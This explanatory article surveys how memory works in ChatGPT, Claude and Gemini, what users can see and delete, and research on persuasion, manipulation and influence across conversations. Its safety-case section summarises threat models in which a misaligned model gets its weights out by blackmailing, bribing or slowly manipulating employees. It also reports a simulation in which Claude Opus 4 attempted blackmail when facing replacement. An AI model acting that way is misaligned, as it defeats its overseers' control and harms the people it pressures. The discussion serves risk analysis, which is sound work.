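# Memory in chat assistants and influence over users across conversations

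## Stateless models, memory and claims that a model cannot manipulate

Memory in a chat assistant is the system that carries information from one conversation with a user into later ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have it, and so do companion apps, which people use more for friendship or romance than for work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) defines memory more generally, as the ability to persist, organise and selectively recall information across interactions.

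Memory saves users from having to explain a nut allergy every time they ask for a recipe. But an assistant with memory can also draw on what a user said months ago when it tries to change that user's mind. How much this adds to a chatbot's power over people is an empirical question, and the answer matters in practice to developers, who have often defended a release by arguing that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm.

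A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). The chat product picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the function behaves. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the weights stay frozen once training ends, so the model does not keep learning while people chat with it. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the new prompt must include whatever the model needs from an earlier call.

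This is true even within a single conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, tells them to send the whole conversation with each new message. (A feature in testing lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, but only for five minutes after the last request.) The model has no record of its own to check this history against, and according to the guide, programmers can make up Claude's earlier replies in it.

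A session is one conversation, from its first message until the user starts a new one. A stateless model starts every session with no information from earlier ones.

### Writing, retrieval and generation

Memory gets round statelessness by saving text outside the model and putting some of it back into the input later. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a paper on how outsiders can plant false memories, write the process in two lines. Let M be the memory store: the saved facts, summaries and past chats that a product can bring into a later session. Let U be what the user supplies now, meaning the typed question plus any attached document or web page. The store then updates as

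M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

where W is memory writing, the step that decides what from the session to save, and in what words. In a later session the user supplies a new input U′, and the assistant's answer y is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Here R is retrieval, which selects stored material and places it in the model's input, and G is generation, in which the language model produces its reply.

Suppose a teacher asks an assistant in March for help with a resignation letter, and mentions that she starts as a hospital nurse in May. U is her request and her draft. W saves one sentence, "The user is leaving teaching and starts as a hospital nurse in May," and leaves out the draft and her complaints about the head teacher. M already held a note that she is vegetarian, so M′ holds two notes. In June she opens a new session and asks for a week of dinners. R selects both notes. G receives the question and the notes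 as a single text, and returns a vegetarian plan with meals that reheat well after a night shift. She had never mentioned night shifts, so the model inferred them from her job.

Each step could have gone differently. W might have saved "the user was unhappy as a teacher", which is also true and would tilt later answers differently. In some systems the model writes the notes itself by calling a tool, while in others, as Pulipaka and colleagues describe, a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Many assistants retrieve notes whose meaning resembles the new message, so a question about dinners may not bring up a note about nursing. The simplest design includes every note. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes this as p = [M ∥ q], where the prompt p consists of all the notes M followed by the question q. The nursing note then accompanies every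 question the woman asks, even when it is irrelevant.

G is the same function in March and June. If R returned nothing, the June answer would be a stateless model's answer. So the March session can affect the June answer only through the stored text or through the woman herself, who may ask for different things because of what she read in March. A tester can switch off the stored text without changing the weights. The effect on the woman is harder to remove, and it exists whether or not the assistant has memory.

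The union in the first equation is a simplification, because a union can only add notes. If the nurse goes back to teaching, M′ will contain two contradictory notes. *Agent Memory* (2026) describes stores that systems also summarise, consolidate, link and rewrite as new evidence arrives. A more accurate formula would be M′ = F(M, U), where F can delete and reword notes as well as add them. Some of these changes happen through background synthesis, which automatically builds or revises memory from many past chats without the user asking. A summary of forty chats can contain a judgement about the user that she did not state in any of them.

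### Context windows, custom instructions and retraining

Lin finds that people alternate between believing the model remembers everything about them and believing it remembers nothing, and attributes both beliefs to not asking where a product stores its information. That information can be in the model's weights, in the text the model is currently processing, or in storage outside the model. Memory here means the outside storage and the steps that write to it and read from it.

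The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A longer window allows a longer session, but it connects two sessions only if the product copies the old one into the new. A product could copy in everything the user has ever typed. *Agent Memory* treats this as the natural baseline and points out that a history spread over many sessions outgrows any fixed window. Even before the window is full, a fact in it can have no effect on the answer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, collects tests in which models underuse material from the middle of a long input and handle well only inputs far shorter than the advertised length.

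Custom instructions are text that a user writes once and the product inserts into every session, for instance "I'm a nurse, keep it short". The model receives them in much the same form as stored notes, but the user wrote them herself, whereas W chose the contents of her memory store.

Companies may reuse chat logs to train later models, as Lin notes, and this retraining changes the weights for everyone who uses the new version. The teacher's resignation letter might leave a faint trace in those weights, but the assistant could not reliably use that trace in June to recognize that this particular user is now a nurse.

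### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement.

This usage largely follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion, the acceptable kind, relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which instils a false belief, is one form of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps these categories and distinguishes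 them from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which changes how the options are laid out.

They also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. On their account, manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts the target's deliberation whether or not it works. It does outcome harm only if it changes the target's beliefs or behaviour to the target's detriment. They measured both manipulative tactics and their effects in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used the tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so counting tactics in a transcript is a poor guide to how much influence took place.

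Other writers define manipulation differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that experts often define it as influencing someone in pursuit of a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) maps the possible definitions by how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and finds no consensus among them.

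One case shows why agreement is difficult. A man tells his assistant in January that he wants to save for a flat. On two quiet afternoons, the assistant suggests a standing order into a savings account, and he puts it off both times. Late one night in April, he writes that he has had a humiliating day and that a younger colleague has just bought a place. The assistant reminds him of what he said in January and offers to walk him through the standing order now. He is tired and ashamed, and he sets up the order.

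Every statement in the reminder is true, the goal is his own, and he will probably be glad of the money, so this looks like rational persuasion. But if the assistant waited for an hour when he was unlikely to argue, it also exploited a weakness, and Akbulut and colleagues would have to count this as a process harm without an outcome harm. The transcript doesn't show which happened, because it would read the same if a similarity search had matched the colleague's new flat with the January note and nothing had chosen the hour. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research while also shaming the client's body.

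The worry depends partly on whether the man would still endorse the reminder after learning why it came when it did. If he had asked in January to be pushed when he felt low, most of the worry would go away. A stateless model could hardly cause this problem, because it would have neither the January goal nor the two refusals unless he repeated them that night.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

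Developers of powerful models increasingly have to explain why they think a model is safe to release, and some researchers want them to do this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The practice comes from engineering, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It spread after accidents in later decades cast doubt on the older habit of checking a design against a list of rules.

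Reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer's safety case has to state an objective. Buhl and colleagues sketch one in which risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more reaches one in ten million. The safety case also has to include arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, which is the set of conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and with what safeguards.

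*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments by comparing them to reasons a diamond might be safe from a robber: he is in jail, he does not steal, the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety, or he is an infant who cannot walk. The last reason corresponds to the inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause a given harm, even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adds that the claim must hold "even absent any safeguards", so filters and monitoring cannot count towards it.

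In the worked example on hacking, the developer picks a threat, such as an amateur who uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure, and chooses test tasks to represent it. If the model does badly enough on those tasks under good testing conditions, the developer infers that it could not give the amateur much help in practice either.

An inability argument does not require anyone to know a model's goals, because a model that cannot cause harm will not cause it whatever its goals are. The argument becomes weaker as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate it poorly for advanced systems, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism of how AI researchers use safety cases. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout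 development, and test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument for their safety. The criticism applies with some force to inability arguments, which rely almost entirely on tests of the finished model.

Even if tests show that a model cannot break into or out of a computer system, it might persuade an employee with the right permissions to copy its weights to an outside server. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) considers this risk for a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such a model might gain from being copied to a server where nobody could restrict it, and if it runs inside the company that built it, it talks to employees all day. The paper therefore splits the claim that the model will not get its weights out into two claims, one about hacking and one about manipulation,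 and calls for separate evidence on each.

They describe several routes. The model might find compromising information about an employee and use it for blackmail, promise a reward, or convince someone in good faith that it deserves its freedom. The slowest route takes many conversations, in which the model earns trust through useful work, builds a profile of each person from past exchanges, and asks for a little more access each time. Unlike blackmail, which needs only one damaging email, this route requires some way to carry what the model learned about a person from one week to the next.

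Most of this is reasoning about hypothetical scenarios, and there was little evidence for it in 2025. The paper cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of a simulation in which it faced replacement. This is evidence that a model will attempt blackmail in a situation designed to tempt it, but it is little evidence of whether a real engineer would give in. According to the paper, nobody had yet tested whether a model could manipulate people in pursuit of a misaligned goal such as disabling oversight.

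Their use of "manipulation" is also broader than the one above and includes bribes, threats and even rational argument. That is the right choice for a safety case, because if an engineer hands over the weights, the outcome is the same whether the model tricked her or honestly convinced her. A developer who shows only that a model cannot deceive people or exploit their weaknesses has therefore not shown that it cannot get them to act on its behalf. The blurry line between persuasion and manipulation matters a great deal for judging how a product treats its users, but much less for a safety case, which has to cover both.

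## What the products store, and what users can see and delete

A developer who wants to show that a model cannot get people to act on its behalf needs to know how much information about those people the product will give the model. This differs a good deal between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As of late 2026, ChatGPT relies mainly on background synthesis, Claude writes short notes during the conversation, and Gemini draws on past chats and, with the user's permission, on Gmail and other Google apps. Most public information about these systems comes from the companies that run them, whose help pages describe how the features are meant to work.

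### ChatGPT

According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of its current system, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with a list of saved notes. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and it relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Users could guess most of what the list contained because they had asked for it. But the notes went out of date, so in October the list would still show the July trip as upcoming.

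In April 2025 OpenAI added background synthesis, which it calls dreaming. For the first year dreaming ran alongside the saved list, because it did not work well enough alone. The June 2026 version, the first that OpenAI treats as a complete memory system, went first to paying users in the United States. OpenAI says that offering it to free users became practical after the computing needed to serve them fell roughly fivefold.

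Dreaming revises old memories as well as adding new ones. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In this example the user supplies nothing, so the formula M′ = F(M, U) from the previous section needs the date as an input too:

M′ = F(M, U, t)

where t is the current time and U may be empty. Someone who stays away for a month can come back to a store that differs from the one they left.

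The revision fixes a real nuisance. In OpenAI's example, a user at home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open and, because of a stale note, gets a list of places serving food at 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore. But the revision also lets the system decide more of what is stored. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* contrasts the old list, which the user managed, with a profile that ChatGPT writes partly from inference. The reviewer kept the feature on and thinks most people should, but she worried that a wrong assumption by the system is hard to see and may affect every later answer, whereas it takes a user seconds to spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves.

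According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the profile can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and the country. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can refer to from the chat history. ChatGPT looks for personal context when this seems likely to improve the answer, not before every reply. It can use what it finds to word a web search, for example by adding the user's diet to a query about restaurants.

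One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how much stored memories can change an answer. A user mentions a work trip to Singapore with a few free days at the end. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the standard sights, with Sentosa, a resort island, as an option for the last day. With memory, it plans the days around wildlife photography, puts off the crowded food halls because the user dislikes cramped seating when alone, and treats strong air conditioning as a requirement for any hotel. It also advises against Sentosa. The user typed none of these preferences into the new session. A real user would see only the second plan and couldn't easily tell which suggestions were missing because of stored memories.

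OpenAI tested three versions of the system, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, on three abilities. ChatGPT had to use a fact about the user correctly in a new chat, follow a preference (offering vegetarian dishes to a vegetarian, say), and answer questions where the right answer depends on how much time has passed. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the scores for the last two versions:

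| OpenAI's internal test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Failures of recall and timing therefore nearly halved, and failures to follow a preference fell by a little over a third. Because these are internal evaluations, they are better evidence that the product improved than of how often it works for an ordinary user, and they do not compare ChatGPT with Claude or Gemini. They also mostly reward ChatGPT for using what it has stored. OpenAI counts requests such as "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences, but otherwise the tests, as OpenAI describes them, would not detect ChatGPT bringing up an irrelevant fact.

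The failure rate is still high. If ChatGPT misses a relevant fact about one time in six when helping users, it would presumably also miss some of the facts that would help it persuade them.

### Claude

Claude used to work in a similar way, with a summary of the user's chats that it updated once a day. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company replaced this summary on 10 July 2026 with separate entries that the model reads and updates during conversations. A small number of business customers still have the old system.

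Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls these entries topics. Claude saves them without being asked, and the user can also tell it to remember something. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take that into account in the next conversation. Topics cover the user's job and projects, their preferred style of communication, and the people and places in their life. Claude shares them with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, when Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers. Each project (a folder of related chats) also has its own memory, which chats outside the project can refer to unless the user changes a setting.

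Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their old conversations. The search appears in the chat as a tool call, a visible step in which the model uses another program, and the reply links to the conversations it drew on.

By default, Claude does not save information about health, race, religion, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. The first time it declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user switch the category on. If the user does so, Claude saves sensitive information from then on, with a notice each time. Switching the setting off removes what it saved. Claude never saves some information, even if the user asks, including criminal history, immigration status, and identity document and bank account numbers.

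This default should keep some of the most exploitable facts about a person out of the store, but it covers only the saved topics. If a user on a paid plan discussed her depression in an ordinary chat last spring, that chat is still in her history, and a search can find it. Private "incognito" chats never enter the history. Among the chats that do, Anthropic describes a specific exclusion from search only for those in which Claude used linked financial accounts.

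Anthropic released memory to subscribers on Claude's Max plan in October 2025, to those on the cheaper Pro plan over the next two weeks, and to free users in March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces memory feature for Claude Pro and Maxinder function for Claude* reported at launch that users could turn memory on in the settings. It also reported that Anthropic said it had tested memory in sensitive areas beforehand, partly to make sure it would not reinforce harmful patterns of conversation. By November 2026 memory was on by default for every consumer plan, including the free one. It is also on by default for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026, while in older organisations each member has to turn it on.

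### Gemini

Google uses the brand name Personal Intelligence for two memory systems. The one that learns from earlier conversations with Gemini is on by default, while the one that reads the user's Gmail, photos and other Google data is off by default.

The conversation-based system came first, in 2025. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced it for selected countries, where it was on by default. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that free users everywhere except Europe were getting it. It later reached Europe, where it is also on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*. Gemini's voice mode has been able to use these memories since June, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info*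 (2026).

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, Gemini refers to saved chats and uses them to generate "personalised insights" about the user. These may include sensitive information from the chats. Google advises users who want to keep a subject out of memory to discuss it in a temporary chat. They therefore have to decide before the conversation starts, which Claude's default does not require.

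Google also lists Memory among the features for which it relies on the user's consent under EU and British data protection law. This seems inconsistent with turning the setting on by default, because consent under that law requires a positive act, and a pre-ticked box does not count. Google may ask for permission in a separate prompt, or it may have changed the default since launch.

The second system connects Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, describes asking Gemini for his minivan's tyre size at a tyre shop. Gemini also suggested all-weather tyres, citing family road trips it had found in his photos, and then read his number plate off another picture.

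Gemini could find the road trips in the photo library without being told about them. In the notation used earlier, the library becomes part of M even though no memory-writing step produced it. A store of chat notes starts out empty and fills with what comes up in conversation, but a mailbox may go back fifteen years and includes what other people wrote to the user.

A user's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's context window of a million tokens by orders of magnitude, so they can't all be copied into the model's input, according to *Building Personal Intelligence*, a technical paper from Google (Venkatachary, 2026). Google calls its solution context packing. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on a coming trip, the model first searches recent emails for the booking, then searches for signs of the user's taste, such as past restaurant reservations. The system selects and condenses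 the results and adds them to the model's input, and Gemini uses them to write its recommendations.

Venkatachary describes several mistakes Gemini can make. It can give one fact too much weight, such as by planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee. It can infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes the music, when the tickets were a present for a brother. It may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. Woodward adds the example of a father whose photo library is full of golf courses, though he goes there only because his son plays. These are all wrong inferences from accurate records, so a user who checked the records would find nothing to correct. Telling the model about a mistake may not fix it either. Venkatachary says Gemini is known to overlook corrections, and gives the example of a user who says they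 don't usually eat steak and gets another steakhouse recommendation a week later.

Google says that Gemini aims not to use connected data to make assumptions about sensitive matters such as health unless the user raises them. This rule covers what Gemini brings up, but Gemini can still access the information and will discuss it if asked.

The connected apps are also less widely available than the chat memory. Google launched them for paying users in the United States in January 2026. Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* reported a worldwide expansion that excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In late November, Google's *Personal Intelligence* still listed those places as excluded, along with Nigeria, and limited the feature to adults with personal accounts. A user in London can therefore have an assistant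 that remembers their chats but cannot use this feature to draw on their Gmail.

The shared brand makes the settings easy to misread. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* describes a writer who pressed "Not now" each time Google invited him to turn on the feature and thought this kept it off. He then found that personalisation from past chats has a separate switch, which stays on regardless of how the user answers.

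### The designs compared

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini: past chats | Gemini: connected apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to save | The system; users can add and correct | The model; users can add and correct | The system; users can add and correct | No one; the data already exists |
| When | In the background | During the chat | From chats in saved activity | At the time of the question |
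| Form | A continually revised profile, or a list in the older version | Separate topics | Insights drawn from chats | Emails, photos, search and viewing history |
| Main sources | Chats, saved memories, instructions, files, connected apps | Chats and Cowork tasks | Gemini chats | Gmail, Photos, YouTube, Search |
| How it comes back | When it seems likely to improve the reply | Topics in new chats; search of old chats on paid plans | When it seems relevant | The model searches, then the system condenses the results |
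| Default | Varies by plan, region and workspace | On for consumers; sensitive topics off | On | Off |
| What the user can see | A summary and a list of sources, either of which may be incomplete | All topics, and links to any chats found by search | A summary with a history of changes, for eligible users | Sources, when Gemini gives them |
| Effect of deleting a chat | Separate saved memories remain | Topics remain | Gemini stops using information from it | The data in the apps remains |

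People can also move memories from one product to another. In March 2026 Google's *Release Notes* announced a tool that gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which then writes a summary of what it remembers. Users paste that summary into Gemini, and they can also upload their whole chat history. Anthropic offers an experimental tool for importing and exporting memories. When a user pastes in a summary, another company's model has written the memories, and any mistaken inferences about the user can be carried over too.

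### What users can see

A user who wants to understand how memory affects an assistant's answers needs to know what the product has stored and which of those items it retrieved for a particular reply.

Going by Anthropic's description, Claude gives users the fullest view of what it remembers. Everything appears under Topics in the settings, where users can open, edit or delete each topic. ChatGPT offers a memory summary, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view. The summary can leave out minor details, details that do not suit a summary, and anything drawn from a source that ChatGPT does not list separately, so reading all of it would not show a user everything that memory can draw on.

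Gemini's memory summary is the newest. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported in November that it sorts personal details into categories such as relationships, work and interests, and keeps a history of changes. Users can check that history to see what a note was before the system revised it. Officially, the summary is for adults in the United States with a paid plan who use Gemini in English. Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country, in a browser but not in the mobile app. Google turned on past-chat memory for most of the world long before it offered those users an official way to read the resulting memories in one place.

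ChatGPT may accompany a reply with a list headed Sources, which can include a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. Part of this gap looks avoidable, because the retrieval step gives the model a definite piece of text that a product could in principle display in full. Showing which lines changed the answer is much harder, since the model processes them together with the question. OpenAI also leaves Sources out when a user shares a conversation by link, so someone reading a friend's chat about a medicine or an election cannot see what personal context went into the replies.

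Users can also ask the assistant directly. Google suggests "What do you know about me?", and 9to5Google mentions asking Gemini whether it used any information from past chats. The model generates these answers like any other response, so they can be wrong. Gemini's explanations of where it found something in connected apps, which Woodward says it will "try" to give, can be wrong for the same reason.

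Even a complete list of sources would not show why an assistant brought up a memory when it did. The man from the previous section, whose assistant reminded him of his savings goal on a bad night, might find the January chat under Sources. He would then know where the goal came from, but not whether the timing of the reminder was deliberate.

### What users can delete

If the nurse from the earlier example wants her assistant to forget that she was once a teacher, the steps she has to take depend on where the product stores that information.

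In Gemini, she deletes the old chats about teaching, and Google says Gemini will then stop using information from them to personalise its answers. Chats also expire after 18 months unless she chooses a different period. If Gemini found her old job in Gmail, she has to deal with the email as well, and the change may take days to reach Gemini.

In Claude, deleting chats does not delete the topics saved in memory. To remove a topic, the user has to delete it in settings or tell Claude to forget it. This can surprise people who expect an assistant to forget a conversation once they delete it, but it also lets them clear out old chats without losing useful notes.

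Deleting a fact takes the most work in ChatGPT. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to remove it from everywhere else it appears, which may include the summary, archived chats, Library files and connected apps. If they miss one, ChatGPT may be able to learn the fact again. Users can also choose "Don't mention this again" in the summary, which reduces future references to the fact but doesn't delete the chat or file it came from. They may then not be able to tell from the assistant's replies whether it has forgotten the fact or only stopped mentioning it.

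Companies keep some data after the user has deleted it. OpenAI may hold logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. OpenAI may also train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Google does not train directly on the Gmail inbox or photo library, but Venkatachary says it trains on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini used in answering. Deleting a note does not undo training that has already happened.

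### Turning memory off

Turning memory off in ChatGPT does not delete past chats. If the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from chats still in the history, possibly including those that took place while memory was off. Claude does not later add conversations to memory if they took place while memory was paused. Claude also has a reset that permanently deletes all memories, including project memories.

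When an employer turns off Claude's memory for the whole organisation, the existing entries remain stored. Employees cannot read or delete them while memory is off, and Claude can use them again if the employer turns memory back on.

Users can limit memory for a single conversation, but the options differ in what they block. A temporary chat in ChatGPT never creates memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. In Claude, a chat run without memory doesn't create topics, but it stays in the history, where a later search can find it. An incognito chat doesn't create topics either, and later searches can't find it. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, and Gemini can use the last 24 hours of the chat as context for its responses.

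OpenAI makes one exception that no personalisation setting controls. Even when memory is off or the chat is temporary, it may make what it calls limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. The exception is plausibly justified, because someone who describes a plan to hurt himself in one chat may ask a harmless-sounding question about medicine in the next, and a model with no access to the first chat could miss the danger. OpenAI's help page does not define which situations qualify.

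The exception probably affects very few conversations, but it means that ChatGPT with memory off is not guaranteed to be stateless. A researcher comparing ChatGPT with memory on and off would need to know whether safety context could have entered the memory-off condition, especially in a study of people in distress.

### When the product makes contact first

In all the cases so far, the user opens the session, but newer features can let the assistant act first. In May 2026 Google began offering Daily Brief to adult subscribers in the United States. It builds a daily overview from Gemini chats and connected apps such as Gmail and Google Calendar, listing immediate priorities with suggested next steps and including a section for longer-term goals. In October Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, which the company's release notes describe as an app where Claude works as a proactive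 agent. Duet uses the same memory as ordinary Claude chats and adds to it.

The man saving for a flat opened the late-night session himself. If he had Daily Brief, the system would choose the subject as well as the answer, and it could show him his savings goal on a morning when he had no plan to discuss money. He might welcome that, since reminders are much of the appeal of such a feature.

An assistant may also have information about good times to raise a topic. In July Anthropic introduced a monthly recap of the topics a user spent time on, their most active day and their peak hour. Anthropic presents it as a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude, and launched it alongside optional break reminders and quiet hours. The figures come from ordinary usage records, which show when a person tends to use the assistant as well as what they talk about.

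## What a record of past conversations adds to repeated influence

An assistant without memory can steadily move a returning user in one direction if it leans that way in every chat. Notes, old chats and usage records therefore add to an assistant's influence only if they let it do something across several conversations that it could not do without them.

Suppose an accountant at a city council has a job offer from a software start-up and three weeks to answer it. She consults an assistant five times, each time in a new session with memory off. On the first Monday she asks for the pros and cons, and on Thursday for a comparison of the two pensions. In the second week she asks for help wording a question to her manager about promotion. On the third Monday she asks how to request a four-day week from the start-up. The start-up agrees, but by Friday night she is starting to have doubts, and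 she asks for help with her reply.

The model's replies happen to favour taking the offer. Nobody needs to have intended this, since training may have rewarded encouraging answers to people with bold plans. The first list puts growth at the top and calls the council job "the safe option". The pension comparison adds the reasonable point that pensions matter less to people who expect to move again. None of the five replies refers to another, but all of them favour the offer. By the second week she is writing "the safe option" in her own messages, and the model, which has no record of introducing the phrase, builds on it.

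With memory off, earlier chats can affect a later answer only through the accountant herself, as with the nurse in June. That is enough for cross-session influence, a change in someone's beliefs or behaviour over several sessions, because the model's answers lean the same way each time and she returns already affected by the earlier ones.

The effect of one conversation on a user may mostly fade before the next, though. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at follow-up. But an assistant that always leans the same way renews the effect in each conversation, and anything the user does under its influence, such as sending a resignation letter, still stands after the effect fades.

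### Trials with repeated contact

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues added a fixed adjustment, called a steering vector, to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B. It made the model's replies warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal, by a set amount. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether the model could use each person's earlier chats.

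People with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people with the colder versions, by about six points on average, and their sadness grew faster over the month. Memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. People found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points in the first session but by only 4 in the twentieth, so repeated exposure does not always strengthen an effect.

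In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar among 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot retained nothing for one group, received summaries of the earlier sessions for another, and received a profile from a survey for a third. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose from session to session in every group, and they rose no faster when the chatbot had memory. Willingness to take the chatbot's advice also rose at about the same rate with summaries as without.

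Both trials estimate a memory increment, which is the influence measured with memory on minus the influence measured with memory off. For most outcomes, the increment was too small to detect. But the trials mostly measured how people felt about a chatbot and how open they were to its advice. Neither measured whether memory helps a model influence a particular decision, such as the accountant's.

Other long studies help less with that question. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report that after three weeks with an AI that habitually affirmed them, people were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. The researchers attribute this to the affirming style. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), users' agreement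 with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over a month. This rise would occur if the AI consistently leaned one way, but also if it was usually right.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta et al., 2026) provides the most natural data for tracking opinions across conversations. In the study, 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with one model about one topic, and reported after each conversation how far their views had changed. The researchers randomly assigned the model and the topic but not memory, so the data can show whether opinions keep changing, but not whether memory causes the change.

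### A fresh session, a long chat and pasted notes

How much memory seems to add also depends on what it is compared with. It can seem to add a lot compared with a fresh session. On the first Thursday, the accountant told the assistant that salary was not holding her back and that she worried about her hours because her father had begun to need care. The stateless model cannot use this on the last Friday unless she repeats it, and it may well start with the salary.

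After the first session of the advice trial, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the advice than those in the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation, even though their assistant had no earlier conversations to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the personalisation instructions, which the control chatbot did not receive. Experimenters who switch memory on may therefore also be changing the prompt.

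Memory adds much less when the alternative is one very long chat. If the accountant kept all five conversations in a single thread, the model would have every word of them, which is more than most notes preserve, and could do nearly everything with them that an assistant with memory can. But people start new chats, and a complaint about sleeping badly may be in a different one. Models also don't always handle long histories well.

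*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent with and without memory on simulated users. Each user worked through 20 problems with the agent, one per session, and refused to make progress until the agent followed their preferences about how to explain things. On medical questions, users of Llama-3.3-70B reached the right answer 45.8% of the time without memory. Putting the full history of past sessions into the prompt reduced this to 44.1%, and the agent often stopped making sense. With notes from past sessions, accuracy was 50.0%, higher than without memory. Across all subject areas, the full history averaged about 21,700 tokens by the end, and the notes about 216.

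On logic puzzles, users corrected an agent that had the last three transcripts less often than one that had the notes (1.68 times per session against 1.89), although they solved fewer puzzles with the transcript agent. Llama-3.3-70B is also an old model by now, and newer ones may handle 21,700 tokens without trouble. That would weaken the case for short notes over transcripts without weakening the case for having some record.

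The accountant could also keep her own file and paste it into each conversation: "Offer from start-up. Worried about hours because of Dad. Would take it at four days." The assistant would then have most of the facts, and she would choose which ones to include. If she changes her mind about the four days, she can delete that sentence.

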